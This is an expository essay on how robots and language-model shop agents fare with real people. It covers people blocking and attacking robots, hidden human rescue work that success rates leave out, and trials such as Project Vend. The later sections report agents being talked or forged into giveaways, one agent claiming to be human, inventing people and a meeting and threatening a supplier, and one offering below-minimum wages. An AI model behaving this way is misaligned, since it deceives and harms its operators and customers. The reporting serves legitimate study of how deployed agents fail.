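When someone blocks a robot, the alternatives to waiting also have weaknesses. If the robot steers around the person, they can step sideways and block it again. If it turns back, as Robovie did, a child can control which way it goes. Pushing through would work, but it would endanger people who cannot get out of the way, such as someone who has fallen. An ordinary safety test would not reveal that people can obstruct the robot, because a robot that stopped every time would pass. Testers would also need someone to keep blocking the robot on purpose.

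In Philadelphia, Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, used this rule to protest. Wilkins (2026), in *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot*, describes her protest as a peaceful stand against the fleet of delivery robots in her neighbourhood. According to Sottile (2026), in *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot*, Marvin often stood in front of the robots before the incident on October 14, 2026, and says she will do it again. The robots presumably behaved as designed each time, and so did not deliver on time.

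Like social robots, driverless cars operate among the public and must stop for people and obstacles. In Denver, a man obstructed Waymo's driverless taxis with his own car and traffic cones and threw eggs at them, according to Stumpf in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*.

A stopped car can also put its passenger in danger. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports that two vandals attacked a stuck Waymo in San Francisco one night in May 2026 while a passenger sat in the front seat. For about ten minutes, as the attackers shattered the windscreen, the passenger could neither sound the horn nor get customer service to move the car. Barmann does not explain why the car was stuck, so the stopping rule may not have been the cause.

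Customers can manipulate software agents in a similar way, by learning which requests an agent will go along with.

### Attacks by adults

Adults have attacked robots in public for years. In 2015, vandals in Philadelphia dismembered and decapitated hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot that had travelled thousands of miles with the help of strangers. In 2017, an animal charity in San Francisco used a Knightscope K5 security robot to patrol the streets around its building. Homeless people nearby accused it of harassing them, and people reportedly put a tarpaulin over it, knocked it over and smeared barbecue sauce on its sensors. The charity withdrew it that December. The motives of hitchBOT's attackers are unclear, but some of the K5's attackers probably objected to what it was there to do.

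More recent attacks often involve food delivery robots. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn't get smashed first* (2026) lists several from the preceding year. A crowd in Los Angeles surrounded a robot and pounded it, and a man in Miami tried to throw one off a bridge. In Sacramento, three men filmed themselves knocking a robot over and slamming it on the pavement. Their video, captioned "Protecting the world from AI", had nearly 2.5 million views. The caption suggests hostility to the technology, but it could equally be a joke, and the men may also have wanted an audience.

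People have also attacked driverless cars. In about two years after Waymo began testing in Chandler, Arizona, in 2017, people attacked its vehicles at least two dozen times, throwing rocks at them and trying to run them off the road. MyNewsLA's *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) reports that Los Angeles police arrested a man in July 2026 for allegedly attacking a Waymo in East Hollywood.

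One person can be responsible for many incidents. Stumpf reports that Denver police attribute at least 30 eggings since September 2026 to the same man. Barmann reports that San Francisco prosecutors charged one man over four incidents in 2025. Thirty attacks in a city may therefore be the work of 30 people or only one, and the right response would be quite different in each case.

Cameras do not always stop such people. Denver police had photographs and video of the man and had identified the car he drove, but the district attorney's office did not believe he had committed a crime, because he had caused no damage. Waymo disagreed, because it had to take the cars out of service and pay up to $2,000 to clean them. The investigation was still open in early December.

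### Asking, withdrawing and getting angry

The simplest countermeasure, asking people to stop, often fails. Robovie's polite requests did not stop the children in Osaka, and people had mixed reactions when the NAO with the free gifts asked them to stop. *Too good to be true* suggests that such a request can encourage abuse if people find it funny. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (2018) summarises several earlier studies in which robots' pleas for sympathy generally left people unmoved.

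If people abuse a robot to get a reaction, it might help to take the reaction away. *Designing Shelly* (Ku, Choi and colleagues, 2018) tried this with a tortoise-like robot for children. When abused, Shelly pulls its head and limbs into its shell and stops all interaction for a while. With a pause of suitable length, this reduced abuse and kept the children engaged. Too short a pause gives a child little reason to behave, while a long one may send everyone away. Children who have done nothing wrong also can't play with Shelly during the pause, though they might then tell the others to stop. Withdrawal suits a toy better than a delivery robot, because a protester wants the delivery robot to stop moving.

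Nishiwaki and colleagues tested anger instead. They concentrated on a single child blocking the robot, because earlier work suggested that abuse is very hard to stop once many children have joined in. In interviews and role-plays, members of their laboratory came up with three ways for a blocked robot to show anger:

- **Furious:** it turned from side to side, swung its arm and talked loudly, quickly and in a higher voice.
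- **Quiet:** it looked down, moved its arm as if swinging a clenched fist and spoke in a lower voice.
- **Scolding:** it pointed at the child and lectured them in language slightly too difficult for their age, so as to seem intelligent.

The software tracked the robot's anger with a score from 0 to 100, which rose by 2 points for each second that someone blocked the robot and fell by 0.5 points for each second that nobody did. The robot showed mild anger from 65 points and strong anger from 95. A child who continuously blocked a calm robot would see mild anger after about 33 seconds and strong anger after about 48. A score of 100 would take 70 seconds without obstruction to fall back to 65.

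In the experiment, 23 children aged seven to nine each spent six minutes with a patrolling Robovie in four conditions: the three kinds of anger and a calm version that only repeated its request. The robot wore a different hat and name tag each time so it would seem like a different robot. An adult helper first showed the child how to block it and encouraged them to try, then sat in a corner. The researchers counted only what the children did while the helper was not involved.

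Children blocked the calm robot an average of 4.65 times and the furious one 2.91 times, a 37% reduction. Quiet and scolding anger did not significantly change the number of times, even though the children rated the scolding robot as more intelligent than the other two angry ones. None of the three kinds of anger significantly reduced the total time children spent blocking the robot. In every condition, some children stood in the robot's way for a long time, even when it acted angry. For a robot with work to do, the total time lost matters more than the number of interruptions, so even fury may not have helped much.

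The interviews suggest why. Nine of the 23 children called the furious robot scary, but 13 said they were curious about or amused by the robots' behaviour. One child said, "It was scary, but I wanted to hear what the robot would say." If curiosity makes children put up with a frightening robot, anger might work better once they have seen all its reactions, or worse if they learn it never does anything to them. A six-minute session is too short to show which.

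The helper's encouragement also made the experiment less like a mall, because it showed the children that an adult accepted blocking the robot. Nishiwaki and colleagues reply that children in real cases often start blocking robots after seeing others do it, and that most children in the experiment paid the helper little attention once they were alone. But children in malls have usually copied other children, so they may stop more readily if adults disapprove.

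### Can a robot get bystanders to help?

A robot can also sound an alarm to draw bystanders' attention. Delivery robots made by Starship Technologies screech when someone picks them up, which may also frighten a thief. The sound reportedly helped prevent some thefts in Milton Keynes, England, in 2020, but reports of foiled thefts do not show how many thieves ignore the noise. An alarm seems unlikely to deter people who are filming themselves for an audience.

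Bystanders might step in if robots show distress. Nishiwaki and colleagues describe one laboratory experiment in which a robot's emotional reactions prompted bystanders to intervene, and another in which other robots' reactions did. Both experiments used small robots and had only two people in the room. In a crowd, each person may expect someone else to act, or may side with the attacker.

A robot's appearance could affect how bystanders feel when someone attacks it. Yang and colleagues randomly assigned 201 adults to watch one of three videos, each about 35 seconds long. In the first, a person broke the legs off a six-legged "spider" robot. In the second, people kicked and pushed a simple two-legged robot until it fell. In the third, people hit, shoved and taunted a humanoid. The viewers rated the robot and their own feelings, and software counted brief angry expressions on their faces.

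| Average | Spider | Two-legged | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| How human the robot seemed | 2.01 | 2.52 | 2.76 |
| Anger viewers reported | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
| Guilt viewers reported | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |
| Brief angry expressions | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

Viewers reported more anger when the abused robot had two legs. However, they reported no more anger for the humanoid than for the simpler two-legged robot, and showed far fewer angry expressions. Yang and colleagues connect this with the uncanny valley, the idea that something almost human can seem eerie. Viewers found the simpler two-legged robot the eeriest, and the researchers think eeriness may increase the urge to protect a robot.

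However, the videos differed in more than the robots' appearance. Repeatedly kicking a robot over as it tries to walk may look crueller than snapping off a leg, whatever the robot looks like. The evidence on guilt is also weaker than the paper's summary suggests, because the difference between the humanoid and the spider was not significant at the usual 5% level. And the study measured feelings about a video, which may not show whether people would intervene in the street, where confronting a stranger can be dangerous.

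These results do not contradict the Osaka interviews, because bystanders and abusers may respond differently to the same robot. A human-like appearance could make a passer-by angrier about the abuse while making the robot a more entertaining target for a curious child. People sometimes help robots that don't look human, too. The Business Times reports that a man in Los Angeles put a small, squat delivery robot back on its wheels. Three hours later he found a pedestrian kicking the same robot and tried to stop him, but the pedestrian kicked it once more.

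Staff could supervise the robot instead, and may have more authority than a passer-by, but Nishiwaki and colleagues note that this would often defeat the purpose of having a robot. Brščić's escape system provides some of the same protection by moving the robot towards adults who are already nearby. However, it was designed for escaping children, and moving towards people would not have saved the robot that a crowd attacked in Los Angeles.

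### Is it wrong to fake distress?

A robot that cries out as if in pain encourages people to believe, falsely, that it feels pain. Marieke Wieringa, a researcher at Radboud University, has warned that companies could exploit people's response to such displays to make money, for example with a virtual pet that looks miserable until its owner pays to feed it.

One reply is that the purpose matters, because the pet's distress pressures someone who has done nothing wrong into spending money, while the robot's is meant to stop someone from damaging it. Nishiwaki and colleagues make a related argument that abusing robots might make people less sensitive to cruelty towards humans, so a robot's limited show of anger could be acceptable in a school, for example, if parents and teachers agreed to it. They also take seriously the opposing view that robots should never frighten or hurt people in this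 way and that society should instead teach people not to abuse robots. They ask who would be responsible if a robot frightened a child too much.

It is reasonable to justify a robot's display of distress by its purpose, but that requires evidence that the display works. People often ignore pleas or find them funny, so there is little reason to fake distress to persuade an attacker. There is more reason to do it to alert bystanders, who might not otherwise notice the attack. Even then, a loud alarm and a true statement, such as "Someone is damaging this robot," could attract attention without pretending that the robot is in pain. Comparing the two approaches on a real street would show whether the pretence helps.

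### How often does abuse happen?

Nobody can give a reliable general rate of abuse per hour of operation. In the Osaka interviews, at least 23 children had seriously abused the robot at one site in 13 days, or nearly two a day. The site was a mall with many unsupervised children, which is an unusually difficult place, so this figure should not be applied to an office or a pavement.

Robots' logs are little help in explaining obstruction and attacks unless they record intent. Lindsey's log, for example, does not show whether a vandal, a curious visitor or someone worried about a collision pressed the emergency button. Figures for insults vary widely. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* cites studies in which abuse made up between 10% and more than 40% of people's comments to artificial agents, while 4% of interactions with Tank included insults. Part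 of the difference comes from counting comments rather than whole interactions.

News reports include only attacks someone noticed and thought worth reporting, and they rarely give the hours the robots worked. Stumpf notes that Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a driver, but that total covers every city, so it can't be used to calculate a rate for Denver's 30 eggings.

Without an attack rate, it is hard to tell whether people are becoming more hostile or there are just more robots to attack. Suppose a delivery robot is attacked once per 10,000 hours of operation on average. One robot working eight hours a day would be attacked about once every three and a half years, while a fleet of 1,000 would be attacked about 290 times a year. Reports would rise as the fleet grew, even if the public's attitude stayed the same.

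At that rate, a three-week trial of one robot would have less than a 2% chance of including an attack. The average could also be misleading, since a fleet might run for months without trouble until one person with a grievance starts seeking out the robots and throwing eggs at them.

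## How do users and staff work around a robot's faults?

Attacks lower a robot's success rate by making it fail at tasks it could otherwise have finished, while help from users and staff raises the rate. If a waiter frees a stuck robot and it then delivers the meal, the log may show only a completed delivery.

### Completed and unaided success

Suppose a robot attempts 100 deliveries and completes 90, but 25 of those only after someone rescues it. Its completion rate is 90%, and its unaided success rate is 65%. Customers care mostly about the completion rate, but anyone deciding whether the robot can work without staff nearby needs the unaided success rate.

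The completion rate can also stay the same when the robot gets worse, for example if a software update makes it get stuck more often but staff free it often enough to make up the difference.

| Invented example | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Completed without help | 65 | 55 |
| Completed after a rescue | 25 | 35 |
| Not completed | 10 | 10 |
| Completion rate | 90% | 90% |
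| Unaided success rate | 65% | 55% |

A manager who looked only at completed deliveries would see no change, even though staff were rescuing the robot 40% more often. If the robot then worked at night, with nobody there to help, 45 deliveries in 100 would fail instead of 10.

People keep a robot going through workarounds as well as rescues. A workaround is something they do outside the robot's design to get a result despite a fault, or to avoid a function they don't want. Many leave little trace in the robot's records.

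| What people do | Example | What the log may contain |
|---|---|---|
| Users adapt themselves | A regular customer learns where to stand and how to speak to a coffee robot | An ordinary successful order |
| Users help the robot | A visitor pushes the museum guide Lindsey after it asks for help | A stop and a recovery |
| Users disable a function | A customer switches off RoboCafé's loudspeaker | Replies recorded as spoken |
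| Staff take on new work | Bistro staff help to fix the coffee robot in Stockton | A gap, then normal service |

Help for Lindsey was fairly easy to count because the robot requested it and could detect whether it was able to move again. When a customer helps a robot by repeating an order more loudly, there is no such request to count. Even the 65% in the example could therefore include deliveries that succeeded only because people had learned to allow for the robot's weaknesses.

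### Helping a coffee robot

*Signal or 'Noise'* recorded what people did when a drinks robot in a university hallway went wrong. The robot was an arm that loaded a capsule into a coffee machine, placed a cup, pressed the button and delivered the drink. It had no barrier, though signs discouraged people from touching anything. If a camera detected a hand in the arm's workspace, the arm paused and a loudspeaker warned the person to move their hand.

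The researchers programmed the robot to make four kinds of error: leaving out the capsule, leaving out the cup, failing to press the button, and failing to pick up the finished coffee. It made at most one of these per drink and then corrected it, so that customers got what they had ordered. It also made unplanned errors, such as dropping a capsule on the floor, which it did not correct automatically.

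The study analysed 39 visits by 49 people, some of whom came in groups or more than once. They experienced 43 errors and visibly reacted to 42 of them, after an average of about 19 seconds. In 44% of cases someone physically helped, for example by getting a cup for the machine. Of the 13 visits with more than one error, people helped in nine and lost interest in six, looking at their phones or walking away, so both happened in at least two visits.

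An uncorrected error often led to others. After dropping the capsule, the robot still made the movements of loading it, closed the machine and brewed hot water. One customer first said "Oh no", then explained that the machine could not make coffee without a capsule. Of the 22 errors that the robot did not immediately recover from, 14 drew further reactions like this, which usually became more explicit.

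Some people who tried to help the robot did so in the wrong way and caused a new error without realising it. The robot got the blame because it could not recognise what they had done. Other help was probably unnecessary, since the robot would have corrected its planned errors by itself. The published figures do not separate needed and unneeded help, so counting all of it as rescues would make the robot look less capable than it was.

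People in groups volunteered far more information about errors than people on their own. The researchers counted speech as volunteered information if it added something beyond the fact that an error had happened, such as a guess that the machine had not punctured the capsule.

| | People alone | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 26 | 13 |
| Errors about which someone volunteered information | 3 of 20 (15%) | 22 of 23 (96%) |
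| Sentences of volunteered information per minute | 0.20 | 2.81 |
| Irrelevant sentences per minute | 0.10 | 4.18 |

Customers who were alone may have understood the errors just as well, but they had nobody to explain them to. A robot that listened for explanations would hear few from these customers, and in groups it would have to pick the explanations out of more unrelated talk.

### Why reactions make a poor error alarm

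If people nearly always react to errors, a robot might use their reactions to detect faults that its own sensors miss. This approach has had some success in laboratory studies, but people in the hallway behaved in many of the same ways when nothing was wrong.

| Behaviour | Share of errors that prompted it | Share of visits with it outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Talking | 49% | 54% |
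| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Laughing | 35% | 33% |
| Physically helping the robot | 44% | 0% |
| Looking shocked | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Freezing | 14% | 0% |

An alarm triggered by smiles would miss 40% of the errors and give at least one false alarm in 62% of visits. One triggered by grimaces would give far fewer false alarms but miss 79% of the errors. Physical help looks like the best single sign of an error, though partly by definition, since people rarely help with something that is going well. An alarm triggered when a customer reaches for a cup may also come too late to prevent the error. With only 39 visits, a figure of 0% does not mean that a behaviour never occurs outside errors.

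Customers sometimes reacted when the robot was working correctly. Some thought it was malfunctioning when it gripped cups tightly or took two at once, both of which it was designed to do. Three of the seven returning customers reacted when a step that had failed on an earlier visit now worked, one of them saying "oh it worked this time". A detector that had learned to associate surprise with failure would classify these successes as failures.

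Phones and passers-by also caused smiles and conversation, and a raised phone could hide a customer's face. *Signal or 'Noise'* suggests interpreting reactions in context, for instance by giving more weight to a reaction that several members of a group share. Knowing what the robot was doing at the time should also help. The study did not test a detector that used such context.

### Pedestrians who make way

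Unlike customers at a coffee machine, pedestrians who meet a delivery robot usually haven't chosen to use it, but they adapt to it too. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2025) walked beside commercial delivery robots in two districts of Seoul, for a week in each. They found that people consistently gave way to the robots, which rarely moved aside for anyone. If a person blocked the path, the robot honked or played a recorded request to get past.

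The robots treated other obstacles differently, making no sound at dogs, boxes, signs or other robots. At least some of the robots could steer around such things, so waiting for people to move was probably a design choice as well as a technical limit. The robots often paused for pedestrians and bicycles, but the pedestrian or cyclist still had to find a way around.

A successful delivery can therefore depend on dozens of people who stepped aside but do not appear in any log. In the busier district, commuters walked fast and rarely looked down, and the knee-high robots had frequent near-collisions and last-minute dodges. Counting only collisions would make the robots' driving look safer than it was, because pedestrians avoided some collisions by reacting quickly. The same robot could do worse on a street with more people who cannot easily move out of its way, such as those using walking frames.

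Cheon and Shin call these findings partial, because their paper mainly presents the walk-along method. They did not count how often people or robots yielded, so there is no rate to compare with other cities.

### The work behind a robot delivery

In the same fieldwork, Cheon and Shin (*Is Robot Labor Labor?*, 2026) also interviewed field operators and the owners and staff of 15 businesses, and talked informally with more than 30 people who regularly shared the streets with the robots.

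The operators followed the robots in casual clothes and face masks to blend into the crowd. They carried phones and controllers, and could change a robot's route or speed or deal with a technical fault. In the morning they drove the robots by hand to their waiting positions. When a customer came to collect an order, the operator hid in a nearby building and came out only if the customer struggled. Cheon and Shin call this "staged autonomy". It resembles a Wizard of Oz study, although these robots did much of the driving themselves.

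Shop staff also had new tasks. They had to take the food outside and load it into the robot, whereas a delivery rider comes in and collects it. They entered preparation times and confirmed deliveries in an app separate from their till. If an order was too big for one robot, they split it and called another. If they were slow to open the lid, the app kept beeping and someone phoned them. One worker, alone at the counter, could not keep up with the alerts.

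Some shops stopped accepting robot orders when they were busy. This was sensible for the staff, but it also removed the hardest hours from the robot's record. The robot's success rate could be high partly because shops weren't using it when it was most likely to fail.

People with no connection to the service also helped. A cargo driver who knew that two robots came past together at lunchtime moved a cart out of their way beforehand. No sensor would register a fault, because the driver had prevented it.

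Some shop workers found robots less tiring to deal with than riders, and several owners valued the publicity more than the deliveries. A salad shop owner said the robot cost nothing and made people curious. These are good reasons for a shop to take part, but they do not show that the robot saves work.

Cheon and Shin propose that regulators require companies to publish how often people intervene and what conditions those people work in. Regulators would need to define "intervention" carefully. Driving a robot to its starting position every morning, for example, might not count because it is routine, even though the robot could not do its job without it.

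### One robot in two kinds of hospital ward

Whether staff accept this extra work depends partly on whether they have time for it. In *Robots in Organizations*, Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) found that wards in one hospital responded very differently to an autonomous delivery robot. Staff in post-partum wards, which care for mothers after birth, made the robot part of their routine. Staff in medical wards resisted the robot, which disrupted their work. They had little tolerance for interruptions and felt that its drawbacks outweighed its benefits. Their corridors were also busier and more cluttered, so the robot broke down there.

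Bakadesuyo's blog post *How do people react to a robot colleague?* quotes a post-natal worker who called the robot "my buddy", while staff on the oncology ward found it extremely annoying. Boinot gives one practical reason for the difference in *A robot as a co-worker?*, a summary of the study. The post-natal unit had a maintenance worker who did not have to transport patients and was always available to load linen onto the robot.

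The earlier example shows how this can happen even if the robot performs identically in both places. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that carrying something by hand takes five minutes and a rescue takes six minutes. Staff also redo the ten failed deliveries by hand. Loading the robot takes one minute on a quiet ward and three on a busy one, where staff must first stop other work.

| Staff time for 100 deliveries (invented) | Quiet ward | Busy ward |
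|---|---|---|
| Loading | 100 min | 300 min |
| 25 rescues | 150 min | 150 min |
| 10 failed deliveries redone by hand | 50 min | 50 min |
| Total with the robot | 300 min | 500 min |
| Total without the robot | 500 min | 500 min |

The robot completes 90% of its deliveries on both wards, but it saves 200 minutes on the quiet ward and none on the busy one, so a hospital-wide average would be wrong for both. If clutter made rescues more common on the busy ward, the robot would take up more staff time there than it saved.

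The wards differed in their patients, social relations and use of space as well as in workload, so the study cannot isolate the effect of workload. *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2010) reports that Aethon, the robot's maker, was using the findings to improve the robot's design.

Hospitals have continued to have similar problems. *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed* reports that a healthcare system in Tacoma, Washington, introduced 14 Moxi delivery robots in 2023 and had suspended the programme by 2025. Nurses said the robots got in the way, and administrators said they did not make financial sense. Delivery time also doesn't measure what nurses notice on the way. An interviewee in Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* points out that a nurse on an errand may hear a patient gasping or notice a dangerous reading on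 a monitor, which a robot would miss.

### The Henn na Hotel

The Henn na Hotel in Sasebo, Japan, opened in 2015 as the world's first robot hotel. By January 2019 it had withdrawn more than half of its 243 robots, according to NHPR's *This Time Humans Triumph Over Robots As They Take Back Hotel Jobs* (2019), a public radio interview with a reporter who had stayed there. The hotel's seven human employees had spent most of their time recharging robots or helping guests when robots failed, and had to work overtime.

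At one hotel, the talking dinosaur robots at the front desk could check guests in but could not copy a passport, so a staff member came out from behind a curtain to do it. Guests still got their rooms, so a count of completed check-ins would have been very high, even though the robots could not complete a check-in unaided when a passport needed copying.

Other robots had more visible limits. The porters could not climb stairs or go outside, so they could not reach most rooms. Churi, the assistant in each room, mistook one guest's snoring for a command and kept waking him by asking what he wanted. Blooloop reports that Churi had replaced the room telephone, so a guest whose robot failed lacked the obvious way to call for help.

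The company gave several reasons for the withdrawal. An official told the South China Morning Post (*AI fail*) that the hotel was bringing back human staff to maintain its standard of service, and that the front-desk robots could not answer questions about local attractions or getting to the airport. Managers also said the technology aged quickly and was expensive to replace, according to Engadget's *Japan's robot hotel 'fires' over half its robotic workers* (2019). The company's president, Hideo Sawada, said some robots were not needed or annoyed people.

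The official said the company had withdrawn the dinosaurs from its front desks, but NHPR reported that the ones in Sasebo had stayed. The Hustle's *Get ready for robot hotels* describes a later mix of human and robot staff at more than 20 of the chain's locations, some with dinosaurs at the desk. A dinosaur that entertains guests may be worth having if the hotel also budgets for a person to handle their passports.

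### When is help good design?

A robot can need help and still be well designed. The CoBots asked bystanders to press lift buttons, which took a few seconds and spared the designers from building an arm. The robot identified what it needed and clearly asked someone who could do it. Help of this kind can be the cheapest and safest solution, and a robot that avoided asking in order to raise its unaided success rate would be worse.

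The same few seconds of help become a hidden burden when the helper has more urgent work, never agreed to help, or has to help so often that the robot no longer saves time. The burden also grows with the number of robots. A company can easily send one employee to follow one robot during a trial, but 100 robots that each needed a follower would require 100 employees. Readers would not learn about this burden from a trial that reported only completed deliveries.

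Users, too, can adapt only so far. Asking customers to speak up is reasonable if nearly all of them can, but some residents in the noisy Stockton bistro gave up and left.

Designers can make some workarounds visible by building them into the product. A mute button on RoboCafé would have let a customer silence the robot without affecting the next customer, and the software could have recorded that its replies were not heard. In Seoul, an operator standing in plain view would cost no more than a hidden one, and customers struggling to collect their food would know whom to ask.

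## What happened when language-model agents were opened to real users?

In Seoul and Sasebo, people did work that the robots' success rates did not count. People do similar work for language-model agents, which have been running small shops and a café since 2025. These businesses are the closest equivalent to robot field trials because the agents have dealt with customers for months and spent real money. Developers often changed the model partway through, and models improve within months, so a result is hard to interpret without the model's name and the date.

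Most of the trials come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI models by having them run businesses.

### A shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set up a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for an experiment called Project Vend. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it under the name Claudius. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, who were Anthropic employees, on Slack. It could also search the web and keep notes. It needed the notes because the shop's full history was too long for its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge and, without telling the agent, also acted as its wholesaler.

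Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products and refused to help with dangerous ones, but Anthropic concluded that it made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. For a time it told customers to send their payments to an account that did not exist. The shop's value fell most steeply when the agent bought a large batch of metal cubes and priced them below cost.

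Customers could also get discounts just by asking. One employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It gave some items away, including a tungsten cube.

Children had exploited a similar weakness in Robovie by standing in its way. Robovie stopped because it was designed not to hit people, and Anthropic suspects that Claudius gave discounts because its training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree. In both cases, people used a deliberately designed behaviour against the system's purpose. Anthropic's employees had an extra reason to keep trying, because persuading Claudius could get them goods such as a tungsten cube, whereas the children got only the robot's reaction.

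On March 31 and April 1, 2025, the agent also claimed to be human. It first described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee objected, it threatened to find another restocking service and said it had signed its contract in person at the Simpsons' address. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees replied that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after writing a note about an invented meeting in which the security team had explained its behavior as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what started the episode or how the agent recovered.

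None of the older robots did anything comparable. Valerie, the receptionist, had a human life story too, but writers had composed it in advance.

Other models had similar trouble with money. By the time of its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, and had used six models to run them. More than 500 people had bought over $14,000 of goods, about $28 each. No agent had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly stepped in.

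During a "happy hour" in one office, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 offered everything for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It sold one customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. When someone asked whether the offer was financially viable, the agent calculated that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 for $40. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders. Another agent on the same model drafted an email to MIT about licensing its algorithms, but human review kept it from being sent. People rescued the agents in both cases, but neither rescue would appear in the shops' sales figures.

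### Which changes helped?

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic added a second machine in San Francisco and opened shops in New York and London. It also gave the agent a customer database, a web browser, a way to collect payment before ordering, and a stock list that showed what it had paid for each item. The business began to make money and loss-making weeks became rare, though it still could not reliably make a profit on its most popular items.

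| Change | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Claudius had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them | Higher prices and longer waits, but more realistic ones; among the most effective changes |
| A separate agent designed and sold branded goods | Many products made a decent profit, and Claudius could focus on food and drink |
| Stronger instructions | Fewer unwise discounts |
| A supervising agent set targets and approved financial decisions | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items, but three times as many refunds and twice as many store credits |

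The supervising agent, Seymour Cash, was probably not much help. It approved about eight requests to treat a customer leniently for every one it refused, and Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite its supervision. Both agents ran on the same model, so the supervisor tended to make the same misjudgements as the agent running the shop. Sobi, the guide robot in Hannover, instead sent its problems to a person who could see on a map what the robot had got wrong.

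The supervisor's figures weren't reliable either. One of its messages gave revenue of $2,649.20 against a quarterly target of $15,000 and put the remaining gap at $12,287.25, about $64 too low.

Anthropic kept adjusting the set-up, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed to the improvement. Part of it may also have come from the customers, because Anthropic notes that its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. The Directions Robot's average score would likewise have improved if fewer people had come to test it.

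Claudius still needed people to step in. It and Seymour Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, to act as its security officer. A customer also talked it into announcing that an employee called Mihir was now chief executive, and the project's staff had to take back control. Anthropic says the agents needed a great deal of human support, some of it to get them out of situations like these. Without a count of these interventions, nobody can calculate how often the shop would have succeeded without help.

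### Reporters try the same agent

After months of trying to trick Claudius, employees did so less often. The agent may have become hard to fool, or people may have got bored, as most of the children did with the robots in the Japanese school corridor. These explanations call for different decisions. Anthropic thought the novelty might be wearing off and looked for new people to test the agent.

The agent went to the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal, where reporters tried the set-ups from both phases. They talked it into giveaways and used forged documents to back up their demands. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the agent gave away its entire stock and went bankrupt. New users soon found ways to exploit the agent, which supports the second explanation, that the quiet in Anthropic's office was due to the employees there.

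The reporters were there to break the agent, so their behavior doesn't show how often ordinary customers would try. But some customers do push an agent without being asked to. A worker at Andon Labs' later shop in San Francisco told Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* that the most consistent thing customers did was haggle with the agent for a discount.

The robot deployments had only a loose equivalent of forged documents. RoboCafé accepted any email address a customer typed, but a false one usually resulted only in the wrong greeting. Claudius could set prices and give away stock, so it lost money when it believed a forged document.

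A later agent did resist a forgery. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a trial in which about 25 Fortune journalists tried to trick Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. Vendo refused to supply firearms and marijuana. One editor then produced a fake letter on hotel letterhead saying that senior staff had approved the request, and Vendo rejected that too. This is encouraging, but models have long been better at refusing to supply dangerous goods than at refusing to give things away. Even Sonnet 3.7 turned down requests for harmful substances while it was giving away tungsten. A forged letter authorising free snacks would be a fairer comparison with the newsroom.

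### Andon Market

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop to the public in San Francisco. It signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the opening hours and hired the staff. Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay.

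Customers buy things by picking up a telephone and telling Luna what they want. An SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot asked for an Olipop, a brand of soda, and Luna replied that the shop did not sell lollipops. This is the same kind of mistake as hearing "boats" for "coats", but the customer heard the wrong word and could easily correct it. The clerk could have sold the drink faster, but the shop's rules did not allow it.

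By September, Luna's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and sales were far below the cost of running the model. Rent is $7,500 a month, so five months of it would explain nearly all of the fall if it comes out of the same money. Still, Luna's only task was to make a profit, and it had not done so. About an hour into one shift, a clerk called Felix told IEEE Spectrum that two customers had come in and neither had bought anything.

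Felix also said, "It's almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. Luna tracks deliveries and writes to suppliers, while the clerks do the physical work. In photos of the floor, it repeatedly mistook a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked for someone to remove it. When it sends Felix to check something in the back, he sometimes ignores the request to avoid leaving the shop unattended, a sensible workaround like those of the shop workers in Seoul. He still considered Luna a decent manager because it was flexible about time off.

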